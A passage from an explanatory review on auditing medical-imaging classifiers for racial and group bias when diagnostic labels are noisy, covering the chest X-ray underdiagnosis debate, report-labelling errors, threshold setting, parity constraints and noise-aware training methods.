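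The reverse error, labelling healthy images as diseased, can raise the recorded miss rate. But if 10% of healthy images in both groups were mislabelled this way, the difference in prevalence would add less than 1 percentage point to the racial gap. These errors could explain the whole gap only if the labels were considerably worse for Black patients.

### Confounding by age and type of disease

Mukherjee, Shen and Liu published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), alongside the first. A confounding factor differs between the groups and also affects the error rate. Age is a likely example, because Black patients in MIMIC-CXR were 2 to 5 years younger on average than White and Asian patients, and younger people's X-rays are more often clear. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves left patients with Medicare, the US insurance programme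 mainly for people over 65, out of their charts because age confounded that group's results.

Glocker and colleagues tested this explanation by resampling the test images so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. For "no finding", the miss rate was then close to 20% in every group in both datasets, and in CheXpert the racial gap seemed to disappear.

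Changing the ratio of ill to healthy patients cannot close such a gap by itself, because the miss rate is calculated only among ill patients. The gap must have closed because the resampled ill patients were more alike across groups in age or type of disease. The type of disease could matter a great deal. In MIMIC-CXR, about 39% of ill White patients but only 26% of ill Black patients had a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that effusions were less common among the patients their model missed than among all ill patients. If a model missed 5% of patients with an effusion and 30% of other ill patients, regardless of race, it would miss 20% of ill White patients and 24% of ill Black patients.

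The resampling result also suggests that the models were not giving Black patients healthier scores because of their race. If they had been, a racial gap would have remained among patients of the same age with the same disease. The researchers found no strong evidence in the models' internal features that the models used race, but they caution that their methods could miss weak effects.

A further test is less convincing. When the model trained at Stanford was tested on the Boston images, and vice versa, the gaps stayed much the same. The paper takes this as a sign that the test patients, not the models, caused the gaps. But "no finding" was more common among Black patients at both hospitals, so both models could have learned to predict it more often for Black patients.

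One gap remained after resampling. The models were less likely to report a pleural effusion in Black patients, whether or not they had one. In CheXpert, they were also less accurate at ranking Black patients by how likely they were to have an effusion. A study of "no finding" alone would not have revealed this problem.

The original authors replied to both critiques. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in *The Pathologist*, that they agreed with several points, including those about prevalence shift, training on biased data and the software that assigned the labels. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before using such models in clinics.

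It is still true that, at a single threshold, the models missed a larger share of the disease that radiologists had recorded in Black patients. If a hospital used such a model to decide whose X-ray a doctor reads first, those patients would wait longer, whether the gap came from their age, their type of disease or their race. The original article similarly argued that lower prevalence in a group does not justify missing more of its cases.

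There is much weaker support for the article's further claim that the models amplify underdiagnosis by doctors. Testing it would require knowing how often doctors missed disease on these X-rays in each group, which cannot be measured using labels taken from the doctors' own reports. Based on the recorded labels, differences between the patients explain most of the racial gap for "no finding".

### Errors in report-reading software

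In these datasets, a radiologist looks at each X-ray and writes a report, and software then converts the report into labels. MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert both use the CheXpert labeller, a program that applies hand-written rules to find mentions of each disease in the report and mark the disease as present, absent or uncertain.

Negation causes some of the labeller's errors. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that found no sign of pneumonia but was labelled as pneumonia. Uncertain wording is another difficulty. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues treated uncertain mentions as negative and labelled an image "no finding" if it had no positive disease label. A patient whose report mentions only a possible pneumonia would therefore be labelled "no finding". If radiologists used cautious wording more often for one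 group, that group's labels would miss more disease.

Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of 0.76 for "no finding" when the CheXpert labels were compared with radiologists' labels. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, cite a score of only 0.54 for the labelling software on MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset that the original study could use to compare racial groups.

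Their own study, which shares two authors with the original one, checked whether these errors differ by race. A radiologist read 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports that the software had labelled "no finding", about 400 each from White patients, Black patients and all other patients. The label was correct for only 64.1% of them. Accuracy did not differ significantly by race or sex, but it did by age, and was lowest for patients over 80.

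Errors this frequent can badly distort an audit even if they are equally common in every group. If 36% of patients labelled healthy are ill, a model with a true TPR of 0.80 and a true FPR of 0.10 for disease would have a recorded FPR of 0.35, and most of its recorded false positives would be patients who are ill.

The evidence that errors are equally common in each racial group has three limitations. With 400 reports per group, a difference in accuracy of up to about 7 percentage points could have gone undetected. For the model just described, a difference that large would create a false gap of about 5 points in the false-alarm rate. The radiologist checked only reports for images labelled "no finding", whereas the disputed miss rate depends on images labelled as diseased. The radiologist also read the reports without seeing the X-rays, and so could find mistakes by the software but not by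 the doctors who wrote the reports.

Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this last problem by using deaths in hospital as a second outcome. They found no difference in death rates between Black and White patients to whom the model gave the same chance of "no finding". Patients in the "other" category died more often than expected from their scores, which is a reason to check their labels. However, deaths are too rare and have too many causes to reveal most overlooked findings.

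Later work on labelling errors has also found clearer differences by age than by race. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* (2024) compared labels from four programs, including the language model GPT-4, with those of three radiologists on 692 MIMIC reports balanced by age, sex and race. The programs agreed with the radiologists on 89% to 92% of labels. The summary of results reports higher error rates in older patients, up to an average of 15.8% for three of the programs in patients over 80, and mentions no racial difference.

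A program can be about 90% accurate for individual diseases but 64% accurate for "no finding". Most diseases are absent from most reports, so the program gets many of the disease labels right easily. The "no finding" label is wrong if the program overlooks even one abnormality. An auditor therefore needs the error rate for the label under study, not an average over many labels.

### Recent audits

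*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, published in 2025, measured the miss rate for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR for a newer kind of model that learns from images paired with text. Miss rates again rose as false-alarm rates fell. Miss rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80, several times the racial gap that Glocker and colleagues found. Even a modest age difference between racial groups could therefore noticeably affect a comparison of their miss rates.

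*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) looked for the cause of racial gaps in CheXpert. It reports a racial gap of 8.7 points in the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure that rises with prevalence even if a model ranks patients no better. An enlarged heart was recorded in 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients, so prevalence may also affect this gap.

The same study describes label noise as an unlikely cause because radiologists disagreed about equally often in every subgroup. But radiologists who all miss the same sign of disease agree with one another, so low disagreement does not prove that the labels are right. The comparison was also small. It included 276 White patients and, if its racial mix matched that of CheXpert as a whole, only about 25 Black patients. A 10% disagreement rate among Black patients would then mean disagreement about two or three people.

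Chest X-ray datasets seldom have both good labels and information about race. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) audits models for rare findings on two datasets. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 78,946 images and records race, but its labels come from radiology reports. Radiologists labelled VinDr-CXR by looking at the images, but it does not record race, and its 1,500 test studies include only 3 to 19 examples of each rare finding. Rafferty and Rajan had two radiologists review labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. The radiologists often disagreed with the labels, but the paper compares subgroups only by age and sex.

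### A sequence of checks

The dispute suggests an order in which to investigate a racial gap. The first three checks need only data that the auditor already has.

| Check | Result for chest X-rays | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Compare recorded prevalence within age and sex groups | "No finding" in 21% of Black and 15% of White women under 40 at Stanford | Age and sex as the whole reason for a difference in prevalence |
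| See whether TPR and FPR move together | They did for "no finding" | A model that is only less accurate for one group |
| Compare groups at separate thresholds | Similar accuracy for "no finding", lower for Black patients' effusions at Stanford | Poorer ranking, if the gap closes |
| Relabel a sample from each group | No racial difference found in 1,200 reports | Differences in label errors large enough for the sample to detect |

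**Prevalence within strata.** Among women over 40 at Stanford, Bernhardt and colleagues found that 9% of Black and 7% of White patients were labelled "no finding". Black women received this label more often in both age groups, so age cannot be the whole reason. Better health, a lower threshold for ordering X-rays and overlooked disease all remain possible. If the difference had disappeared within each age group, the auditor would have had less reason to suspect the labels, although overlooked disease in one racial group could still have hidden a real difference in health.

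At this stage the auditor should also compare error rates among patients of similar age with the same disease, as Glocker and colleagues did by resampling. A gap that disappears in this comparison comes from the mix of patients, at least according to the recorded labels, but it still affects the patients whose disease the model misses.

If the TPR and FPR are both higher in one group, the model flags patients in that group more readily, and if both are lower, it flags them less readily. The cause could be the mix of patients, a difference in prevalence that the model learned, or training labels that miss one group's cases. If the TPR is lower and the FPR is higher, either the model separates ill from healthy patients less well in that group or the test labels are less accurate for it.

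**Separate thresholds.** The auditor can choose a threshold for each group that gives the same miss rate, then compare false-alarm rates. In the earlier calculation with normally distributed scores, changing the threshold for Black patients to give a 19% miss rate would raise their false-alarm rate from 21% to 28%, the same as for White patients, so the gap would be entirely due to the threshold. This comparison is only for diagnosing the gap and does not mean that a hospital should use different thresholds.

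Separate thresholds would not close the gap for pleural effusion at Stanford, because the model ranked Black patients less accurately. Only 7% of the images came from Black patients, so the model had few to learn from. Their effusions may also have been harder to see, or their labels less accurate. Even if separate thresholds had closed the gap, the labels could still have been inaccurate, because the model could have learned to reproduce their errors.

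Radiologists should relabel a sample that includes both recorded cases and recorded non-cases, as in the earlier relabelling calculation. They should read the X-rays, not the reports. According to *From Detection to Mitigation*, radiologists cannot identify a patient's race from a chest X-ray, so those who see only the image are unlikely to treat the groups differently. If about 64% of labels are correct, the auditor needs roughly 700 images per group for a 5-point difference in label accuracy to reach statistical significance.

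Relabelling cannot correct for undertesting, because it covers only patients who had an X-ray. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients in US emergency departments are less likely than White patients to get diagnostic imaging, after adjustment for other differences.

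## Setting thresholds, enforcing parity and training with noisy labels

Developers also use TPRs, FPRs and the gaps between groups to build classifiers. They choose a threshold that gives an acceptable FPR, and some constrain training to keep the gaps small. If the labels are wrong, either step can make a classifier miss more patients.

### Choosing a threshold

Stanley and colleagues also tested how wrong labels affect the choice of threshold in their mammogram experiment. The experiment grouped patients by scanner maker, not race, with Hologic scanners producing 89% of the images, GE 8% and Fujifilm 3%. In one group, 30% of the patients with grade C had the wrong label. The researchers set the threshold to give an overall FPR of 10% in the validation set, once with the original validation labels and once with labels that had the same errors as the training data. They calculated the final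 TPRs from the original labels.

| Group with changed labels | Validation labels | TPR, Hologic | TPR, GE | TPR, Fujifilm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original | 0.915 | 0.914 | 0.923 |
| Hologic | Original | 0.898 | 0.943 | 0.938 |
| Hologic | Changed | 0.518 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| GE | Original | 0.914 | 0.780 | 0.941 |
| GE | Changed | 0.901 | 0.726 | 0.931 |
| Fujifilm | Original | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.750 |
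| Fujifilm | Changed | 0.910 | 0.904 | 0.728 |

When the errors were in Hologic's labels, the same model had a TPR for Hologic images of 0.898 at the threshold chosen with the original validation labels and 0.518 at the threshold chosen with the changed ones. About 19% of the images recorded as not dense were really dense. The model would have flagged most of these at the original threshold, giving a recorded FPR of roughly 25%. Lowering this to 10% required a threshold so high that the model missed almost half of the dense Hologic images. By the same rough calculation, more than four fifths of the remaining recorded false positives were dense images with the wrong label.

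The size of the affected group matters because all groups share one threshold. There were too few GE images to move the threshold much. But the model had learned to give dense GE images lower scores, so its TPR for them fell to 0.780 even with the original validation labels. Correct validation labels therefore helped most when the errors were in the majority group.

The model could learn a separate pattern for GE because it could tell the makers' images apart without error. The researchers also tried three randomly formed groups, which no model could tell apart, and changed labels in one of them. The TPR stayed at about 0.91 in every group with the original validation labels, but was about 0.83 in every group with the changed ones. An equalised odds audit would have found almost no gap in the second case, although the model was missing about twice as many dense images as with the original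 validation labels.

The GE and Fujifilm results may be the closer comparison for racial groups, because models can recognise race almost perfectly in chest X-rays and the racial group with less accurate labels is often a minority. However, images from different scanners may be easier to tell apart than images of patients of different races. Stanley and colleagues also tried only one error rate in one direction and assumed the original labels were right.

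The threshold would move much less for a rare condition than in this experiment, where half of the patients' images showed dense tissue. If 3% of patients were ill and the records missed 27% of the cases at random, a threshold with a true TPR of 0.90 and a true FPR of 0.10 would have a recorded FPR of 0.107, so a developer aiming for 10% would barely change it.

A developer can also choose a threshold that catches a set share of recorded cases. Cases missed at random do not affect this choice, but if doctors missed the harder cases, the developer will set the threshold too high. It is safest to choose the threshold using patients whose labels experts have reviewed. With 400 confirmed healthy patients, the margin of error for an FPR of 10% is about 3 percentage points.

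### Where enforcing equal TPRs does harm

When a developer adds a parity constraint to training, the training procedure looks for the model with the fewest errors among those whose gap between groups is below a chosen limit. The developer can calculate both the errors and the gap only from recorded labels.

In Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues, two groups have identical patients, but only one group's labels are all correct. In the other group, ill and healthy patients are equally likely to be mislabelled. If the developer requires equal TPRs on the recorded labels, the classifier must flag ill and healthy patients at the same rate, which makes it useless for both groups.

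The proof relies on the assumption behind Lemma 1, which fails for most classifiers, but the mixing formulas lead to the same conclusion. Since the patients are identical, a classifier that ignores group membership has the same true TPR and FPR in both groups. In the group with correct labels, the recorded TPR is the true TPR. In the other group it is q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR, where q is the share of recorded cases who are truly ill. If q is below 1, the two recorded TPRs can be equal only if the true TPR equals the true FPR.

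Allowing a small gap does not help much. In the earlier example where the dataset recorded 80 of group B's 800 healthy patients as ill, q was 200/280 = 0.71. With the gap limited to 0.02, the TPR could exceed the FPR by at most 0.07.

If the classifier can tell the groups apart, the developer can meet the constraint in other ways. In the same example, the recorded TPRs were 0.80 in group A and 0.60 in group B. The developer could lower the threshold for B, which would cause more false alarms in that group, or raise it for A, which would miss more of that group's cases. The classifier would still have some use, but either change would make its true TPRs unequal when they had been equal before.

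Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on US census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They changed 30% of the women's labels at random, left the men's labels alone, and trained one model with an equal-TPR constraint and one without.

| | Women, no constraint | Women, equal TPR | Men, no constraint | Men, equal TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.924 | 0.983 |
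| FPR | 0.534 | 0.781 | 0.468 | 0.843 |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

Men's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, although none of their labels were wrong. The figures imply that the positive label was the lower income, which about 69% of men and 89% of women had, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been about that accurate for each group. The constrained model was only slightly more accurate than this for men and slightly less accurate for women.

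This experiment supports the theorem only loosely. The men and women in the data are not identical groups. According to the mixing formulas, the gap in recorded TPR would have been about 0.03 with or without the constraint, so something other than the constraint may have caused part of the loss. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error for the comparison.

### Where enforcing parity helps

By contrast, *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that an equal-TPR constraint can lead a developer to the best possible classifier even when the labels miss most of one group's cases.

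Suppose group A has 3,000 patients and group B has 1,000. In each group, the best possible rule flags a fifth of the patients, and 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others are ill. Group A's labels are all correct. In group B, half of the ill patients, chosen at random, are labelled healthy, and no healthy patients are labelled ill.

| | A | B, true labels | B, recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
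| Flagged by the best rule | 540 ill, 60 healthy | 180 ill, 20 healthy | 90 cases, 110 non-cases |
| Not flagged | 240 ill, 2,160 healthy | 80 ill, 720 healthy | 40 cases, 760 non-cases |

A developer who minimised recorded errors without any constraint would flag no one in group B, because recorded non-cases outnumber recorded cases even among the patients at highest risk. Under an equal-TPR constraint, flagging no one in B would mean flagging no one in A either. That would remove 20 recorded errors in B and add 480 in A. The best rule already meets the constraint, with a recorded TPR of 0.69 in both groups, and makes the fewest recorded errors of any rule that does.

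Blum and Stangl give a general condition for this to work. If r is group B's share of all patients, η the error rate of the best rule and m the missed-case rate, the developer recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2m) − η] > 0

This holds for any missed-case rate below 100% if group B makes up at most a quarter of patients and η is below a third. The proof assumes that training data is unlimited and that both groups have the same prevalence and a best rule of the same accuracy.

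Equalised odds requires equal FPRs, so a developer who enforced it on the recorded labels would have to reject the best rule. That rule's recorded FPR is 60/2,220 = 0.03 in group A and 110/870 = 0.13 in group B, because the missed cases it finds in B count as false positives.

Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. They are right if ill patients are missing from the dataset, because the best rule then flags a smaller share of group B. If only the labels are wrong, the best rule in the example flags 20% of each group and so satisfies demographic parity. It has fewer recorded errors than any other rule that satisfies demographic parity.

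In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan report simulations that support this use of demographic parity. They generated data in which the true label was unrelated to the group, made some of one group's labels wrong, and trained classifiers that enforced parity to different degrees. Classifiers that enforced parity more strictly were less accurate when judged by the wrong labels but more accurate when judged by the true ones. A hospital that compared such models using its own records could therefore reject the more accurate ones.

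Wick and colleagues also propose a training penalty based on the squared difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities. A developer can calculate it on a large set of unlabelled patients. Wick and colleagues caution that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the recovery result to arbitrary data distributions. The extended result still requires the most accurate classifier to be fair, and it places conditions on that classifier's robustness and on the amount of bias.

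### Which result applies to a hospital

Wang and colleagues suggest that parity constraints help when label noise is the same in every group, but in Blum and Stangl's model all the errors are in one group. Both theorems also assume equal prevalence. The main difference is that Theorem 1 includes healthy patients recorded as ill, who lower the recorded true positive rate of even a good classifier.

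| Situation | Effect of requiring equal recorded TPRs |
|---|---|
| One group's cases missed at random, equal prevalence | Can recover the best classifier |
| Healthy patients in one group recorded as ill | Makes a fair classifier worse |
| One group's harder cases missed | Can leave a true gap in place |
| Prevalence really differs | Can exclude the most accurate classifier |

In the earlier example where doctors missed group B's harder cases, the classifier already satisfies the constraint on the recorded labels, so enforcing it would leave the true TPR gap of 0.16 unchanged.

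When prevalence differs between groups, the classifier with the fewest errors usually has unequal TPRs. The earlier model, which used one normally distributed measurement and flagged patients with a risk of at least 0.5, had a TPR of 0.62 at a prevalence of 20% and would have a TPR of 0.46 at a prevalence of 10%. A hospital may still want equal TPRs, but it would have to accept more errors to get them.

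Labels that require a positive test should contain few false diagnoses, which fits Blum and Stangl's model. But clinicians who undertest a group tend to miss its milder cases, which does not fit the model well. Labels from billing codes may include enough false diagnoses to cause the harm in Theorem 1. A developer considering a parity constraint should first find out which kind of error the records contain.

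### What parity penalties cost

Enforcing parity can also cause problems when the labels are right. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, review research showing that enforcing equalised odds makes calibration differ more between groups, and cite work by Pfohl and colleagues on healthcare data as evidence. They also list the 2022 study *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* among those in which enforcing fairness made performance worse for everyone.

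A newer method seems to have smaller drawbacks. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training penalty that concentrates on the worst-off group, where groups can be defined by age, sex or race. In each small batch of training images, the method finds the group whose recorded cases have the lowest average score and the group whose recorded non-cases have the highest. The penalty then pushes the lowest-scoring cases in the first group above the non-cases, and the highest-scoring non-cases in the second group below the cases.

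They tested it on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma. Their disparity score is one minus the average of two ratios: the lowest TPR divided by the highest, and the lowest FPR divided by the highest. This score is not comparable with the equalised odds difference. In the earlier three-group example, the score would be 0.14 and the difference 0.07.

For race, the score fell from 0.316 to 0.174 on the X-rays and from 0.398 to 0.249 on the eye scans. The chance of ranking a random case above a random non-case fell by 0.007 from 0.749 on the X-rays and by 0.006 from 0.845 on the eye scans. Five older methods reduced this chance by 0.008 to 0.022 on the X-rays and by 0.008 to 0.061 on the eye scans.

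Kurian and colleagues did not study label noise, which could make this penalty harm the patients it is meant to help. If the records miss many of one group's cases, a good model will still give those patients high scores, which raises the average score of the group's recorded non-cases. The method would then treat the group as over-diagnosed and train the model to lower the missed patients' scores.

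### Training methods that allow for label errors

Noise-aware training is meant to produce a classifier that predicts the true label, even though most or all of the training labels are recorded ones that may be wrong. Each method needs some information about the labelling errors, which a hospital would have to obtain.

| Method | Required knowledge | Possible source in a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected loss | Missed-case and false-record rates in each group | Reference tests or expert review of a random sample |
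| Alignment points | True labels for a small sample | Chart review |
| Expectation-maximisation for undertesting | Who had the test, and what clinicians knew beforehand | Test orders and health records |
| Calibration penalty | Missed-case and false-record rates in each group | Reference tests or expert review of a random sample |

**Noise-corrected losses.** A loss is the penalty for a prediction during training. Let L₁ be the loss if the patient is ill and L₀ the loss if the patient is healthy. With a missed-case rate m and a false-record rate f, Wang and colleagues replace the usual loss with

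recorded case: [(1 − f) × L₁ − m × L₀] / (1 − m − f)

recorded non-case: [(1 − m) × L₀ − f × L₁] / (1 − m − f)

If the errors are class-conditional, the corrected loss equals the true loss on average. In the running example, group B had 120 recorded cases and 880 recorded non-cases, with m = 0.4 and f = 0. The loss for a recorded case becomes 1.67 × L₁ − 0.67 × L₀. The 120 recorded cases then count as 200 cases and cancel 80 of the non-cases, which gives the true totals of 200 and 800. But all 200 resemble the cases that doctors found, so if doctors missed a different kind of patient, the model does not learn to recognise them from the corrected loss.

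A second version, called peer loss, subtracts the loss computed on a mismatched pair that combines one patient's features with another patient's recorded label, so always predicting the more common label gives no advantage. If half of a group is ill, the developer needs to know only m + f for that group. Otherwise the developer also needs the group's prevalence.

Wang and colleagues combined both losses with parity constraints and tested them on data with artificial errors. On the census data, the equalised odds difference was 0.084 for a model trained on the wrong labels, 0.015 with the corrected loss and 0.012 with peer loss. On a set of 1,000 credit records, however, the corrected loss raised the difference from 0.027 to 0.118. The constraint used with the corrected loss also relies on Lemma 1, so in the running example it would underestimate group B's TPR and lead the developer to flag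 more patients in B without good reason.

Those results used the true error rates. Wang and colleagues also estimated the rates from the data using confident learning, which trains a model on the recorded labels and counts a recorded non-case as a probable missed case if its score is at least as high as the average score of recorded cases. If the model has learned to give low scores to the kind of patient whom doctors overlook, this count will leave those patients out.

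Correcting labels that need no correction can also do harm. On the original census data, the two methods raised the equalised odds difference from 0.005 to between 0.035 and 0.038. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0% with the corrected loss and to 81.2% with peer loss. A hospital should therefore have evidence of label errors, from tests or expert review, before it uses either method.

Tjandra and Wiens first train two networks on a small set of patients whose charts have been reviewed, called alignment points. One network predicts illness, and the other predicts from a patient's features and recorded label whether that label is correct. They then train on all patients, giving less weight to labels that the second network rates as less likely to be correct. This alone would reduce the influence of groups with many such labels, so the method increases the weight of every patient in those groups.

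This approach allows for feature-dependent noise and does not require the developer to know any error rates. Tjandra and Wiens used intensive care data from Boston to predict acute respiratory failure, and scored the models on a measure that combined ranking accuracy with how similar TPRs and FPRs were for White and non-White patients. Their method scored 0.84 and the next best scored 0.81. It performed well in most tests when between 20% and 80% of the reviewed patients came from the minority group, but got worse when nearly all of them came from one group.

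The reviewed set was 2% of the training data, or about 250 hospital stays. At a prevalence of 4.5%, it would have included about 11 true cases, and the researchers kept half of the set for validation. That seems very few from which to learn what kind of case doctors miss. The artificial errors were also unlike undertesting. In some tests, the researchers reversed the labels of 20% of White patients and 40% of non-White patients. Since fewer than 5% of patients were ill, at least three quarters of the wrong labels in each group must have been for healthy patients recorded as ill.

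Many hospitals already review charts to check their automated labels, so they may have suitable data, although chart review cannot correct for undertesting.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, designed an expectation-maximisation method for datasets that count untested patients as healthy. It starts with a model trained only on tested patients, then alternates between two steps. In the first, tested patients keep their labels, and each untested patient gets the model's current estimate of their chance of illness. In the second, the model trains on these labels and estimates, with a penalty that lowers the predicted risk of untested patients.

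The penalty is stronger for patients who were likely to get a test, given their features and race. Patients in an undertested group were less likely to get one, so the penalty lowers their predicted risks less. This counteracts an ordinary model's tendency to rank them too low.

In one set of simulations, the new method had a 0.787 chance of ranking a random case above a random non-case, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients had a higher chance, 0.815, but its largest difference between the groups' performance curves was 0.083, compared with 0.060 for the new method.

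Chang and Wiens also tried to predict sepsis in 5,301 White and Black intensive care patients. About 90% had a blood culture, so the researchers treated the recorded labels as true and simulated undertesting. In the main comparison, their method's ranking accuracy was 0.620, compared with 0.593 for the best alternative and 0.633 for a model trained on the original labels. Three alternatives had smaller differences between the racial groups than their method did. With ranking accuracy this low, none of the models would be of much use to clinicians.

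The method requires no estimate of the missed-case rate, and a hospital's records show who had a test. But it assumes that the test is accurate, that race does not affect illness once the features are known, and that the features include everything relevant that clinicians saw. If doctors order cultures because patients look unwell, and nobody records how they looked, tested patients will be sicker than untested patients with the same features. The method also provides no information about kinds of patients whom clinicians never test.

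Zhang and colleagues study group sufficiency, an equal-calibration criterion that requires patients with the same score to have the same chance of illness, whatever their group.

Suppose that, in both groups, 30% of patients with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis. If group A's labels are correct and group B's miss 40% of cases at random, the true share is 30% in A and 0.30/0.60 = 50% in B. The paper proves that, under class-conditional noise, equal calibration on the recorded labels carries over to the true labels if the groups' error rates are the same, but generally does not if they differ. When prevalence differs between the groups, equalised odds is not guaranteed to carry over even if the error rates are the same.

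Their remedy is a penalty on how much a patient's group helps to predict the true label once the score is known. The true labels are missing, so the penalty uses each group's error rates to correct for the noise. In tests on eight datasets, none of them clinical, it reduced the calibration gap by up to 7.2%. This seems to mean percentage points, since some relative reductions were much larger. In income data, for example, the gap fell from 0.038 to 0.019 with no loss of ranking accuracy. In law exam data, one version reduced the gap from 0.099 to 0.050, but ranking accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.26, far worse than guessing.

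The researchers either supplied the true error rates or estimated them with confident learning. They acknowledge that estimating the rates is impossible in general without further information or assumptions, and that feature-dependent noise would bias the method.

### Comparing models without true labels

The researchers who developed these methods could compare them against labels they trusted, but a hospital has to choose between models using its own records. Of the several ways to select a model that Zhang and colleagues tried, choosing by prediction error on correct labels gave the best performance and the smallest calibration gaps, while choosing by prediction error on the noisy labels gave mediocre performance and slightly larger gaps. The corrected loss of Wang and colleagues lets a developer compare models on noisy labels, but only if the error rates are right.

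Chang and Wiens recommend monitoring a model's predictions in practice before using it, for example by running it alongside clinicians' decisions. If clinicians decide who gets a test during this trial, the new labels will have the same gaps as the old ones, unless the hospital also tests a random sample of the patients the clinicians didn't select.

The hospital could also use expert-reviewed patients for training, choosing the threshold or the final audit, but it should use different patients for each. A model may have memorised the labels of its training patients, and a threshold chosen to suit one sample will look better on that sample than on new patients. Splitting 300 reviewed patients equally three ways leaves 100 for the audit. At 5% prevalence, they would include about five cases across all racial groups, too few to compare TPRs.
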